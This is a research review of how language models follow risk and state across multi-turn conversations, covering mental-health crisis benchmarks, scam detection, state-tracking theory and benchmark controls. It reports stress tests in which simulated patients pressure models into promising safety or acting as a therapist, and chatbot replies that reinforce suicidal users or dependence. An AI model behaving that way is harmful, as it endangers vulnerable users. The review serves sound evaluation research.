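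Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 conversations on a 47-item form, with at least three clinicians per conversation. Vowels and colleagues then calibrated a GPT-4o judge against the clinicians' consensus and used it to score the models. The judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. A consensus varies less than one clinician's ratings, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. The 151 conversations also seem to include those the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer is one of the two lead researchers, paid for part of the work.

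The table shows scores out of 100 across the 125 configurations. "Combined risk" covers clinical judgement and risk exploration.

| Measure | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement, including recognising risk | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk exploration | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| Combined risk | 89.7 | 52.4 | 96.1 |
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score (98.96), and Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined-risk score. Nearly all the models were supportive and recognised the risk. They differed mainly in risk exploration, which means finding out things like how immediate the danger is, what triggers it and what protects the person. A kind and fluent reply was therefore a poor indicator of whether the model would ask the necessary questions.

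More reasoning didn't help on average. It lowered the combined-risk score in 21 of 30 comparisons, but the average change was only −0.58 points and could be due to chance. Prompting models to act as a warm source of emotional support raised the score of the weakest model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, from 52.4 to 70.3 but made almost no difference on average.

The near-perfect recognition scores are weak evidence of risk tracking. The judge scores the conversation as a whole, so a model that recognises the danger in turn 18 can get the same credit as one that recognises it in turn 4. The danger is imminent in 89 of the 160 risk profiles and low in only 15, so many patients probably make it fairly plain before the end. The combined-risk score also doesn't penalise false alarms, because it is based on questions that don't apply to patients without a risk.

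GPT-5.5 came first overall in K-Bench, but it was one of the four models that met Peart and colleagues' standard in at most 6% of conversations with scattered cues. Although the two groups use different standards, the topic of conversation probably explains much of the difference. K-Bench's patients are there to talk about their problems, while the user in the other study wants help with everyday tasks.

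### Early distress in simulated crises

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at timing in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide, and used GPT-5 to turn them into 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's messages pass through three to five clinical stages, from early signs to a severe crisis. Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini rated each reply as making further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

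Of the replies that it judged harmful, 54.8% came in the first two stages, when the distress was still indirect. Those stages also contain about half of all the scored messages, so the excess is only about five percentage points, although the researchers describe the result as a concentration of harm in the early stages. Suicide scenarios have three stages, homicide scenarios five and the other four conditions four each. With equal numbers of scenarios and similar numbers of messages per stage, stages 1 and 2 account for 12 of every 24 stages, or 50%.

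The rate of harmful replies at each stage is more informative:

| Stage | GPT-5 (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) | Euryale 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 35.2 | 30.8 | 60.9 |

GPT-5's rate halved between stages 1 and 3, and two of the other models also improved as the distress became clearer. Euryale, a model that people often use for role-play, got slightly worse. In one conversation, a user described putting household accounts and documents in order for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and responsible, which would have been reasonable if the user hadn't shown signs of suicidal thinking earlier.

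However, the judge read a description of the scenario, including the expected outcome, which the models did not see. It did not read the earlier conversation. In one scenario, a young girl is delighted that the chatbot remembered her puppy's name and calls the chatbot her secret best friend. A warm reply seems harmless unless the reader knows that the scenario ends in severe dependence. The judge may therefore have rated some early replies as harmful only because it knew the outcome, and the researchers hadn't yet checked its ratings against those of clinicians. Every scenario also led to a crisis, so a model that treated all users as in danger would have done well.

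### Being drawn along

In *The Slow Drift of Support* (January 2026), Cheng, Kang and colleagues studied whether models abandon their own limits under pressure. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients who each talked to DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. The patients tried to get the model to cross a boundary, for example to promise that they would be fine, act as their therapist or agree to be their main support. GPT-5.2 also judged whether the model had crossed a boundary, and the conversation ended as soon as it had.

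When the patient followed a fixed plan of slowly rising pressure, the models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21. When the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness, the models crossed a boundary in 88% of conversations, but sooner, on average at turn 4.64. About half of the violations were promises of certainty or safety.

These results don't establish a slow drift, because small probabilities add up over many replies, as they do over repeated chances to intervene in the housing test. A model with a constant 10% chance of crossing a boundary in each reply would cross one in 88% of 20-turn conversations, on average at about turn 7. The observed average under the fixed plan is somewhat later, which suggests that the chance rose during the conversation. But the patients were designed to begin with everyday topics, so their demands rose too.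 The early failures with the adaptive patient also suggest that pressure matters more than length. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers could make the same final request in a fresh chat, or replace the model's earlier replies with more guarded ones.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations, provides some evidence that risky behaviour persists. After a reply that reinforced the user's attachment to the chatbot, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. This could be because models are influenced by their own earlier replies, or because some users keep asking for affection and others never do.

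OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, the model correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but may respond less safely after many more messages. A model that does this has recognised the danger at least once, so a simple inability to recognise it can't explain the later failure.

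### Noticing without acting

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that recognising suicidal thoughts and responding well to them are distinct tasks. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the two separately, but apparently on individual messages, so their benchmark can't show whether a model tracks changes in risk over a conversation.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to separating the two within a conversation. It tests a safety layer added to a chatbot. A small classifier reads each new message together with the earlier ones. If it flags a risk, a reasoning model checks whether the risk is real. If it is, the layer gives the chatbot instructions for handling the situation. At that point, the researchers continue the simulated conversation twice from the same history, once with the layer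 and once without it.

Five licensed psychologists rated the replies. With the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Without it, the chatbots ignored or dismissed the risk in fewer than 2% of cases. When they failed, they usually addressed the danger but did too little, for example by leaving out questions or crisis resources. So their main problem in these conversations was responding adequately to the risk, not noticing it. This may not apply to fainter signs, because the psychologists rated only replies to risks they considered serious enough to act on.

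The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5-chat without the layer runs from 27.9% to 85.9%, and the psychologists agreed only moderately on which responses were proper. The layer also wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe conversations, and the researchers didn't assess how its instructions affected those conversations. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company that developed the layer.

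ChatGPT now has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, along with training to recognise risk that emerges over time. The company reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Without the absolute rates, this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

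### When did the conversation become unsafe?

To score a model turn by turn, researchers need to know when the risk began. Areias and colleagues had the psychologists label every user message in 662 conversations as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. The scale reads like that of Cohen's kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns.

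Another measure, Gwet's AC1, was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80). Most turns are plainly safe, and agreement on such a common label counts for less in alpha. The lower alpha therefore mostly reflects disagreement about the few risky turns, which are the ones that matter here.

At least two psychologists considered 426 of the conversations unsafe. They placed the start of the risk at the same turn in 61.3% of these, one turn apart in 13.4% and further apart in 25.4%. If experts agree on the turn only about 60% of the time, a model that picks the labelled turn about that often may be as good as an expert. A much higher score could mean that the model has learned the habits of the people who labelled the data.

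The safety layer detected 92% of the unsafe conversations but only 57% of the unsafe turns. Its first alarm came at the reference turn in 55.3% of unsafe conversations, later in 34.8% and earlier in 1.9%. The researchers counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist had flagged it, so the reference turn is the first that any of them flagged, and a psychologist working alone would often look slow by the same standard.

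The choice of rule can also change other scores. When the researchers required a majority of psychologists to agree, the layer's precision on conversations about harming others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, although its output was the same.

Scam researchers have an easier task because a request for money happens at a definite point, whereas distress often has no such point. Later events can't show when the risk arose either, since, as Vowels and colleagues note, no available method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough. A turn-level score for these conversations is easier to trust if it allows a margin of a turn or two and is reported with a human expert's score under the same rule.

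## Tracking a changing state: theory and controlled tests

Four of the six models that Peart and colleagues tested responded much better to five worrying cues in one message than to the same cues spread over a conversation. Such a model may read every message correctly and still fail to track the present situation, because no single message describes that situation and the model has to combine them.

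*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes looking something up from keeping track of it. The transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, keeps the whole text available and looks back at whatever seems relevant. This works well for finding a stated fact, but less well when the fact keeps changing and nobody states its latest value. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to say whether it is higher or lower than each guess. The model answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. Each answer sounds fine on its own, but no number is both below 41 and above 70.

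Mozer and colleagues' explanation is that information moves only upwards through a transformer's stack of layers. If the model works something out about an early word in layer 20, it can use the result for later words only from layer 21 upwards. In another example, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. They suggest that the lower layers used the more common meaning because the earlier conclusion was unavailable there. They consider this a fundamental limitation of the design, but also say that newer models make the mistake much less often, so models can evidently work around it.

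### Following people who swap rooms

State tracking means working out the present condition of something after a sequence of changes. If s<sub>t</sub> is the state after event t and x<sub>t</sub> is the event itself, then

s<sub>t</sub> = f(s<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose three people swap rooms:

| Event | Ana's room | Ben's room | Cleo's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 |
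| Ben and Cleo swap | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each event is easy to read, but you can't work out where anyone is now from the last one alone. The order also matters. If Ben and Cleo had swapped before Ana and Ben did, Ana would have been in room 3 after two events instead of room 2.

Researchers like this task because a model can't do well by recognising a suspicious phrase or knowing how such stories usually end.

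### What a fixed number of layers can't do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, regardless of the length of its input. Each layer processes all the words at once, so the model can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next token. Tracking a long list of swaps may require more steps than that.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, describes this limit in terms of circuits. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, and whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. In NC<sup>1</sup>, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates can't grow too fast.

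*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) combines two older results. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. So if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, no such transformer can track five objects correctly through lists of rearrangements of every length. Three objects are easier because a shortcut based on counting works with a fixed number of layers.

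Written-out reasoning removes this limit. If the model writes down everyone's room after each swap, it can handle the next swap by reading its last line and making only one update. The number of steps then grows with the text the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that it is enough for the number of steps to grow in proportion to the input's length.

The limit also depends on the network's design. In Merrill, Li and colleagues' *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), three quarters of the layers are recurrent, meaning they update a compact state as they process the text. Such hybrids can in principle follow changes that a pure transformer can't. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear are also hybrids, but Merrill and colleagues point out that these models lack a modification to the recurrent layers that matters for this ability.

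The impossibility result still rests on an unproved assumption, TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, which Lee called a conjecture on 18 November 2026. Six days later, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) described a major new result in a neighbouring area, Anthropic's computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, differ. The proof shows that a polynomial called the permanent requires very large circuits of additions and multiplications. It doesn't settle whether TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, so that conjecture still appears to be open.

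### Why a scam comes nowhere near the limit

Even a proof of the conjecture would matter little for PreScam, whose conversations average 3.87 rounds. A transformer can combine neighbouring events in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that each layer doubles the number of events covered. Four events require two layers and 1,000 require ten. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, has 40. Mozer and colleagues rightly add that training may never find a solution that exists, but that would be a problem with training, not with the number of layers.

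The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of state in Lena's situation. Once she has sent Harris her licence, she can't take it back, and "ownership confirmed" changes from no to yes when she makes her checks. To find the present value of either, a reader needs only the latest message that changed it. Lee describes StateBench, a benchmark that sorts tracking tasks into four levels, from values that never change to values that are repeatedly swapped between variables. The theorem applies only to the hardest level, and Lena's facts belong near the easy end, so it wouldn't apply to them however long the conversation became.

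The hard part of following a scam is uncertainty. In the room task every event is explicit, whereas Harris never announces what he is doing. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, study this kind of problem in computer programs, where a program may swap two values at random and later print one of them. The reader then has to keep a probability for each possible state. When new evidence rules some states out, the probability of each remaining state q becomes

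b′(q) = b(q) / Σ b(k)

where the sum covers all the states that are still possible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that Harris is an impostor, a 20% chance that he owns the apartment but has already rented it to someone else, and a 20% chance that the offer is genuine. The ID check rules out the impostor, which leaves 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 50% for each of the others. Lena is safer than before, but she still needs to call the management company.

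Real evidence is rarely this decisive, and a model must also learn which evidence counts. Siems and colleagues found that a small transformer learned to track shuffled variables only when the training programs printed their values often, and it did worse as they printed fewer. This may matter for scams, because people who write about them seldom record how much danger the victim was in after each message. But the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

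### How trained models follow swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models that had learned the task. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and trained it on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the arrangement after each rearrangement.

To see how the model tracked the arrangement, the researchers changed the first event in a sequence, then restored the model's original internal activity for part of the text and checked whether the original answer came back. They also trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from the activity in each layer. Both tests suggested that the models combine neighbouring events in ever larger groups, much as in the pairing scheme above. They found no evidence that any model simulated the events one by one.

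Some models added a shortcut. Every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and this parity alone rules out half of the possible arrangements. These models computed the parity early and the rest of the arrangement separately. The shortcut is a little like PreScam's position-only baseline, because if every event is a single swap, the parity depends only on the number of events and not on who moved.

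The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Both methods worked perfectly up to about the length of the training sequences, after which accuracy dropped steeply. Models without the shortcut usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with it. Even a perfect score at one length therefore can't show how a model will do on longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary language.

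### A thousand swaps

Lee tested much stronger models on longer lists. Each document listed five people and their rooms, followed by up to 1,000 lines recording who had swapped with whom. The models had to give everyone's final room without running code. Lee used five documents of each length.

In a second condition, the models only had to list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and an ordinary program applied them in order. The table shows how many of the 1,000-event documents each model solved. A dash means Lee reports no result.

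| Model | Reasoning alone | Listing swaps, with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 | 5 |

Three of the ten models solved every document by reasoning alone, so some current LLMs can follow a state through 1,000 changes. But Terra, Luna and Qwen placed only about one person in five correctly, no better than guessing, although they had read every swap correctly in the other condition. This is the clearest example of models reading each event correctly but failing to track the resulting state. Nemotron's score of zero is less informative, because each time the model used all 32,768 of its allowed tokens before answering.

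A model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 swaps without a mistake. Over four events, the same model would make no mistakes 99.6% of the time, so such occasional errors can't explain poor scores on short scams.

Some models failed on far shorter lists when they didn't write out their reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B was right about the state after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 cases, and in 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. Two rearrangements are far below any theoretical limit. According to Lee, the wrong answers typically repeated the latest rearrangement, so the model may have misunderstood what "state" meant, and writing out the steps may also have corrected that. With written steps, it was still right in all 50 cases with 32 rearrangements, but in only one of four cases with 256.

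The theorem can't fully explain failures in practice, because models also fail at levels of StateBench where it doesn't apply. At one of these levels, GPT-6 Sol solved 1 of 30 long items, and 4 of 30 with more effort and a larger token allowance. When it only had to extract the changes for a program to apply, it solved all 30.

In conversations, by contrast, the model did better without the external program. On 150 questions about the current state of things in long chat histories, GPT-6.1 Terra, which had solved none of the 1,000-event documents, scored 94.7% alone and 86.0% with the program. Ordinary conversation seldom requires applying a thousand swaps in order and more often requires judging whether anything has changed at all. Lee also tested this on comments from software projects, where someone may write that a task is moving to the next release without naming the release. A small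 model trained on such comments identified the recorded value 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that relied on how common each value was. Lena's lockbox code poses the same kind of problem, because the reader must decide whether a working code is evidence of who owns the apartment.

### The same task at once or in pieces

Another group of experiments changes only how the user presents the task. Suppose Lena asks what she will pay over her first three months if the rent is $900, the deposit is one month's rent and the first month is half price. The answer is $3,150. In the split version, she first asks what she will pay over three months, then mentions the rent, then the deposit, then the discount. The model replies to each message, and by the last one it has the same information as in the original version.

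*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) introduced this comparison and tested 15 LLMs on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports that performance fell by 39% on average in that study. Most of the loss came from greater unreliability rather than lower aptitude. When Laban and colleagues repeated the same conversation, the best attempts stayed fairly good, but results varied much more overall. That fits a model that has the ability but doesn't use it consistently.

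The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the task lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored best when given everything at once, but Luna lost the least, so skill at the complete task doesn't guarantee skill at the split one.

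Part of the loss can come from the wording, because splitting a question also means rewriting it. To separate the two effects, Handa and Azad also gave models all the pieces in one message. They tested ten models on 750 questions that require several facts, such as when the creator of a certain film was born. Without access to documents, splitting the question lowered the average score by 17%. For the largest model in each family, rewording alone lowered the score by about 6%. When a search system retrieved documents using everything the user had written so far, splitting lowered the score by 11.7%.

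These losses are smaller than 39%, but they may understate the effect of splitting. Each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model that replied four times had four chances. For some of the search systems, repeating earlier information in later messages removed nearly all of the loss.

### Three explanations for the loss

Laban and colleagues mainly blamed *premature answers*. After learning only the rent, a model may tell Lena that she will pay $2,700, and then fail to revise this properly when she mentions the deposit and the discount. The most direct test is to train models to wait to answer until they know enough. Ming Li proposed rewards for this in 2025, and Li, Li and colleagues cite such training as one way to reduce the loss. Even if the training worked, it wouldn't show that premature answers cause all of the loss, because it could also improve other habits.

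Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user wants. A model may take Lena's next remark as approval of its last answer when she means to correct it. To test this, they had an LLM rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request before passing it to the model. The table gives average scores on four kinds of task.

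| Model | Everything at once (%) | In pieces (%) | In pieces, then rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with everything at once, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Rewriting recovered 57% to 62% of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tried a memory tool and a summary on GPT-4o-mini, but these raised the score only to 56.5% and 54.7%, respectively, so forgetting is probably not the main problem. DeepSeek's score fell a great deal even though it reasons before answering, so reasoning is a less reliable remedy here than in the room task.

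The experiment doesn't isolate misread intent, however, because the rewritten request also leaves out the model's own earlier replies and puts the scattered facts in one place. One of the rewriting model's rules was to collect the numbers the user had given and ignore the AI's responses. The experiment also counts against Liu, Zhu and colleagues' argument that better models can't solve the problem because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. The user has revealed every piece by the end of each conversation, and the rewriting model, working from the same text, recovered more than half of the loss.

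A third possible cause is *the model's own earlier replies*, which remain in the conversation and may mislead it. Li, Li and colleagues tested this in 2,973 conversations by replacing all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model answer the last message again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain is about a seventh of the average loss from splitting, so earlier replies account for only a small part of that loss overall.

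The average combines large gains and large losses. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped greatly when the model chose actions for a program to carry out (+0.223) and hurt when the model wrote code (−0.133), perhaps because earlier drafts of code are worth keeping.

Next, Li, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting had hurt the model. In 151 of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, because each conversation offered about six replacements and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any change. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they also reran the original text. Compared with these reruns, replacing a reply still raised the score by a modest 0.085 on average.

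Real chats show the same problem. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 carried over something inappropriate from an earlier reply in 14.3% of 729 turns. In one example, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and then another, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over something it no longer sees. The retest also doesn't show that the new answers were better. There is stronger evidence from split mathematics problems, where removing the replies recovered part of the loss.

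Medical conversations provide the best evidence against this third explanation, that a model's own earlier mistakes mislead it. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 238 real exchanges between patients and doctors on Reddit. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the patients' opening questions and 59.0 on their third questions. Replacing its earlier answers with the doctors' should have raised the second score if its own mistakes had misled it, but the score fell to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse with the doctors' answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly.

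Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder, which would lower scores even if the model followed the conversation perfectly. This is plausible, but they didn't measure difficulty directly. GPT-5's answers were about six times as long as the doctors', so replacing them may also have removed useful explanations. Asking the same follow-up as a complete question in a new chat would be a better test.

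Premature answers and misleading replies can't explain the PreScam results, because the models there apparently had no earlier answers of their own. Of the three causes, only a misread request is still possible. In the housing test, three models did better turn by turn even though they saw their earlier answers. Misleading replies could matter more in the mental-health conversations, where the model is one of the speakers.

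### Forecasting real events

Forecasting results suggest that LLMs are not generally poor at judging how a situation will develop. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares bots with people on questions about real events. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), which covers questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

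This is strong evidence against the broad claim that LLMs can't reason about events as they unfold, but it is weaker evidence about how well they follow a conversation. A forecasting question specifies what counts as a yes and by when, whereas PreScam's "termination" was open to interpretation. A bot can also gather the evidence afresh for each question, so it doesn't have to keep a running estimate across messages. Finally, a forecasting bot is given its question, but nobody asks Lena's assistant how likely it is that Harris owns the apartment. It would have to think of that question itself, probably while she is asking for help with the lease.

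## How a benchmark can separate recognising cues from following events

In most collections of scams, suspicious wording and real fraud go together, so a detector can do well on wording alone. Suppose a benchmark has 50 scams and 50 honest conversations, and a detector that looks only for deadlines and flattery classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. If the researchers instead write half of the scams without deadlines or flattery and put deadlines into half of the honest conversations, the same detector gets only 50 right, which is no better than guessing.

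| Benchmark | Scam, suspicious wording | Scam, plain wording | Honest, suspicious wording | Honest, plain wording | Wording-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording usually fits | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Wording crossed evenly | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The first benchmark can't show whether a detector recognises cues or follows events. A second detector that follows events but gets every tenth conversation wrong, whatever the wording, also scores 90% on it. So does a third that is right 95% of the time when the wording fits and 45% of the time when it doesn't. On the crossed benchmark, the three detectors score 50%, 90% and 70% respectively. The crossed scores don't estimate how well a detector would protect people, because real scammers probably do use more deadlines than honest landlords. Estimating that protection requires a separate, ordinary sample.

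### Small edits that change the right answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. Experts take an item from an existing test and edit it slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions form a contrast set for the original. For example, "We ate spaghetti with forks" becomes "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", and the last two words now describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. A parser that had scored 95.7% on a standard test analysed both sentences correctly in only 17.3% of such pairs. Guessing between the two readings would get both right 25% of the time, so the parser seems to have usually kept the same reading after the edit.

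The measure here is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. A wording-only detector gives the same answer to both versions of Lena's story, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Consistency also tends to fall as sets get larger. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets every item right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five.

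Gardner and colleagues edited ten language benchmarks, and the models they tested scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited versions. The largest drop was on DROP, a reading test with many questions about numbers and the order of events. The model tested on DROP scored lower on edits that reordered events (F1 of 47.3) than on edits that added reasoning steps (67.5). These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores matter less than the method. Edited tests like these, called contrast sets, can only reveal failures, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody thought of.

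A benchmark can apply the same method to a whole story by including matched legitimate conversations. For example, the housing study by Xu and colleagues combines each of five states of the trust chain with each of three wordings. Within each rental scenario, the evidence and the request also arrive at the same points in every version, so a detector can't use timing to identify the scams.

### What each control rules out

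If a *position-only baseline* matches the detector, the detector may have learned only that danger tends to come late. The baseline's score can depend on whether it uses the final number of turns, which is unknown during the conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looks for signs inside models that a user's request still lacks information. Relative position, meaning the turn number divided by the final number of turns, predicted its labels with an AUC of 0.934. A baseline that used only observable facts, such as the turn number and the length of the text so far, reached 0.68.

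Comparing conversations at the same turn doesn't fully solve this, because turn 3 is nearer the end of a short conversation than of a long one. Relative position still scored between 0.70 and 0.88 at single turns. In their work on speech acts, Yuan and colleagues shortened the civil conversations in their training data so that length wouldn't reveal the label. Tran and colleagues point out that some earlier studies of derailment assumed that a conversation's final length was known and others didn't, which makes the studies' scores hard to compare.

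Other accidental clues need baselines too. The eRisk competitions, which have run since 2017, test systems that detect signs of depression and other risks in social media posts. Chiu (2026) reports in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* that depressed users in the training data had written about 2.6 times as much text as other users at every stage. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) found in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* that the date of a user's latest post alone gave an F1 of 0.78 on the 2017 data. The organisers had collected the two groups of users in different ways.

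A *latest-message-only* control shows the detector each new message without the earlier ones. If its score hardly changes, single messages were enough to achieve that score. The scoring has to use the detector's current estimate, because counting an alarm at any point in the conversation hid most of the drop in performance when Tran and colleagues tried this. Researchers should also train or prompt the restricted detector for single messages, so that the input isn't unfamiliar.

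*Shuffled turns* keep all the messages but remove their order. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to small networks that wrote replies. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the real reply more predictable. On everyday conversations, shuffling the earlier messages raised a transformer's perplexity only from 28.7 to 29.6, and a recurrent network's from 32.9 to 36.3. The transformer predicted the replies better than the recurrent network, even though it evidently made little use of message order. It had only two layers, so this result is weak evidence about current LLMs.

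Comparing several kinds of context is more informative. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (2026) tested a system that recognises emotions in recorded speech. Its accuracy was 68.4% without context, about 70% with context from an unrelated conversation, 75.9% with the right context shuffled and 79.1% with it intact. Adding the right context in shuffled order therefore raised accuracy by about 7.5 points, and putting it in order added another 3.2.

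A system can also use the order of events and still perform worse than one that ignores it. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026), shuffling patients' medical histories made a neural network worse overall, but simpler models that ignored order outperformed the network even when it received the histories in their original order. The network also missed fewer of the patients who went to hospital when the histories were shuffled. With the histories in order, it gave recent events more weight, so it may have given too little weight to an important diagnosis from years before.

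Random shuffling has two weaknesses as a test of scam detection. It can produce nonsense, such as Lena signing the lease before she has seen the advertisement, so a model may do worse because the text is confusing. For this reason, Liu and colleagues put the pieces of each task into a natural order in their study of misread intent. Shuffling can also move the demand for money to the beginning. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) avoided a similar problem when it varied the order of users' personal disclosures but kept the average depth, the deepest disclosure and its position constant. Only 6 of 832 comparisons differed significantly. A scam test could likewise keep the latest message in place and shuffle only the earlier ones.

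The effect will also be small if most conversations don't depend on order. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) shuffled turns in training data and found that the damage was mainly in dialogues whose later turns relied heavily on earlier ones. Researchers can write conversations that depend on order. Suppose Harris has already given Lena an account for the deposit. In the first version, he sends her a different account, and she then writes that the management company has confirmed the latest one he sent. In the second, she writes this before he sends the different account. Both orders make sense, but in the second version nobody has confirmed the account that Lena is about to pay. Because the messages are identical, a detector that ignores order must give both versions the same score.

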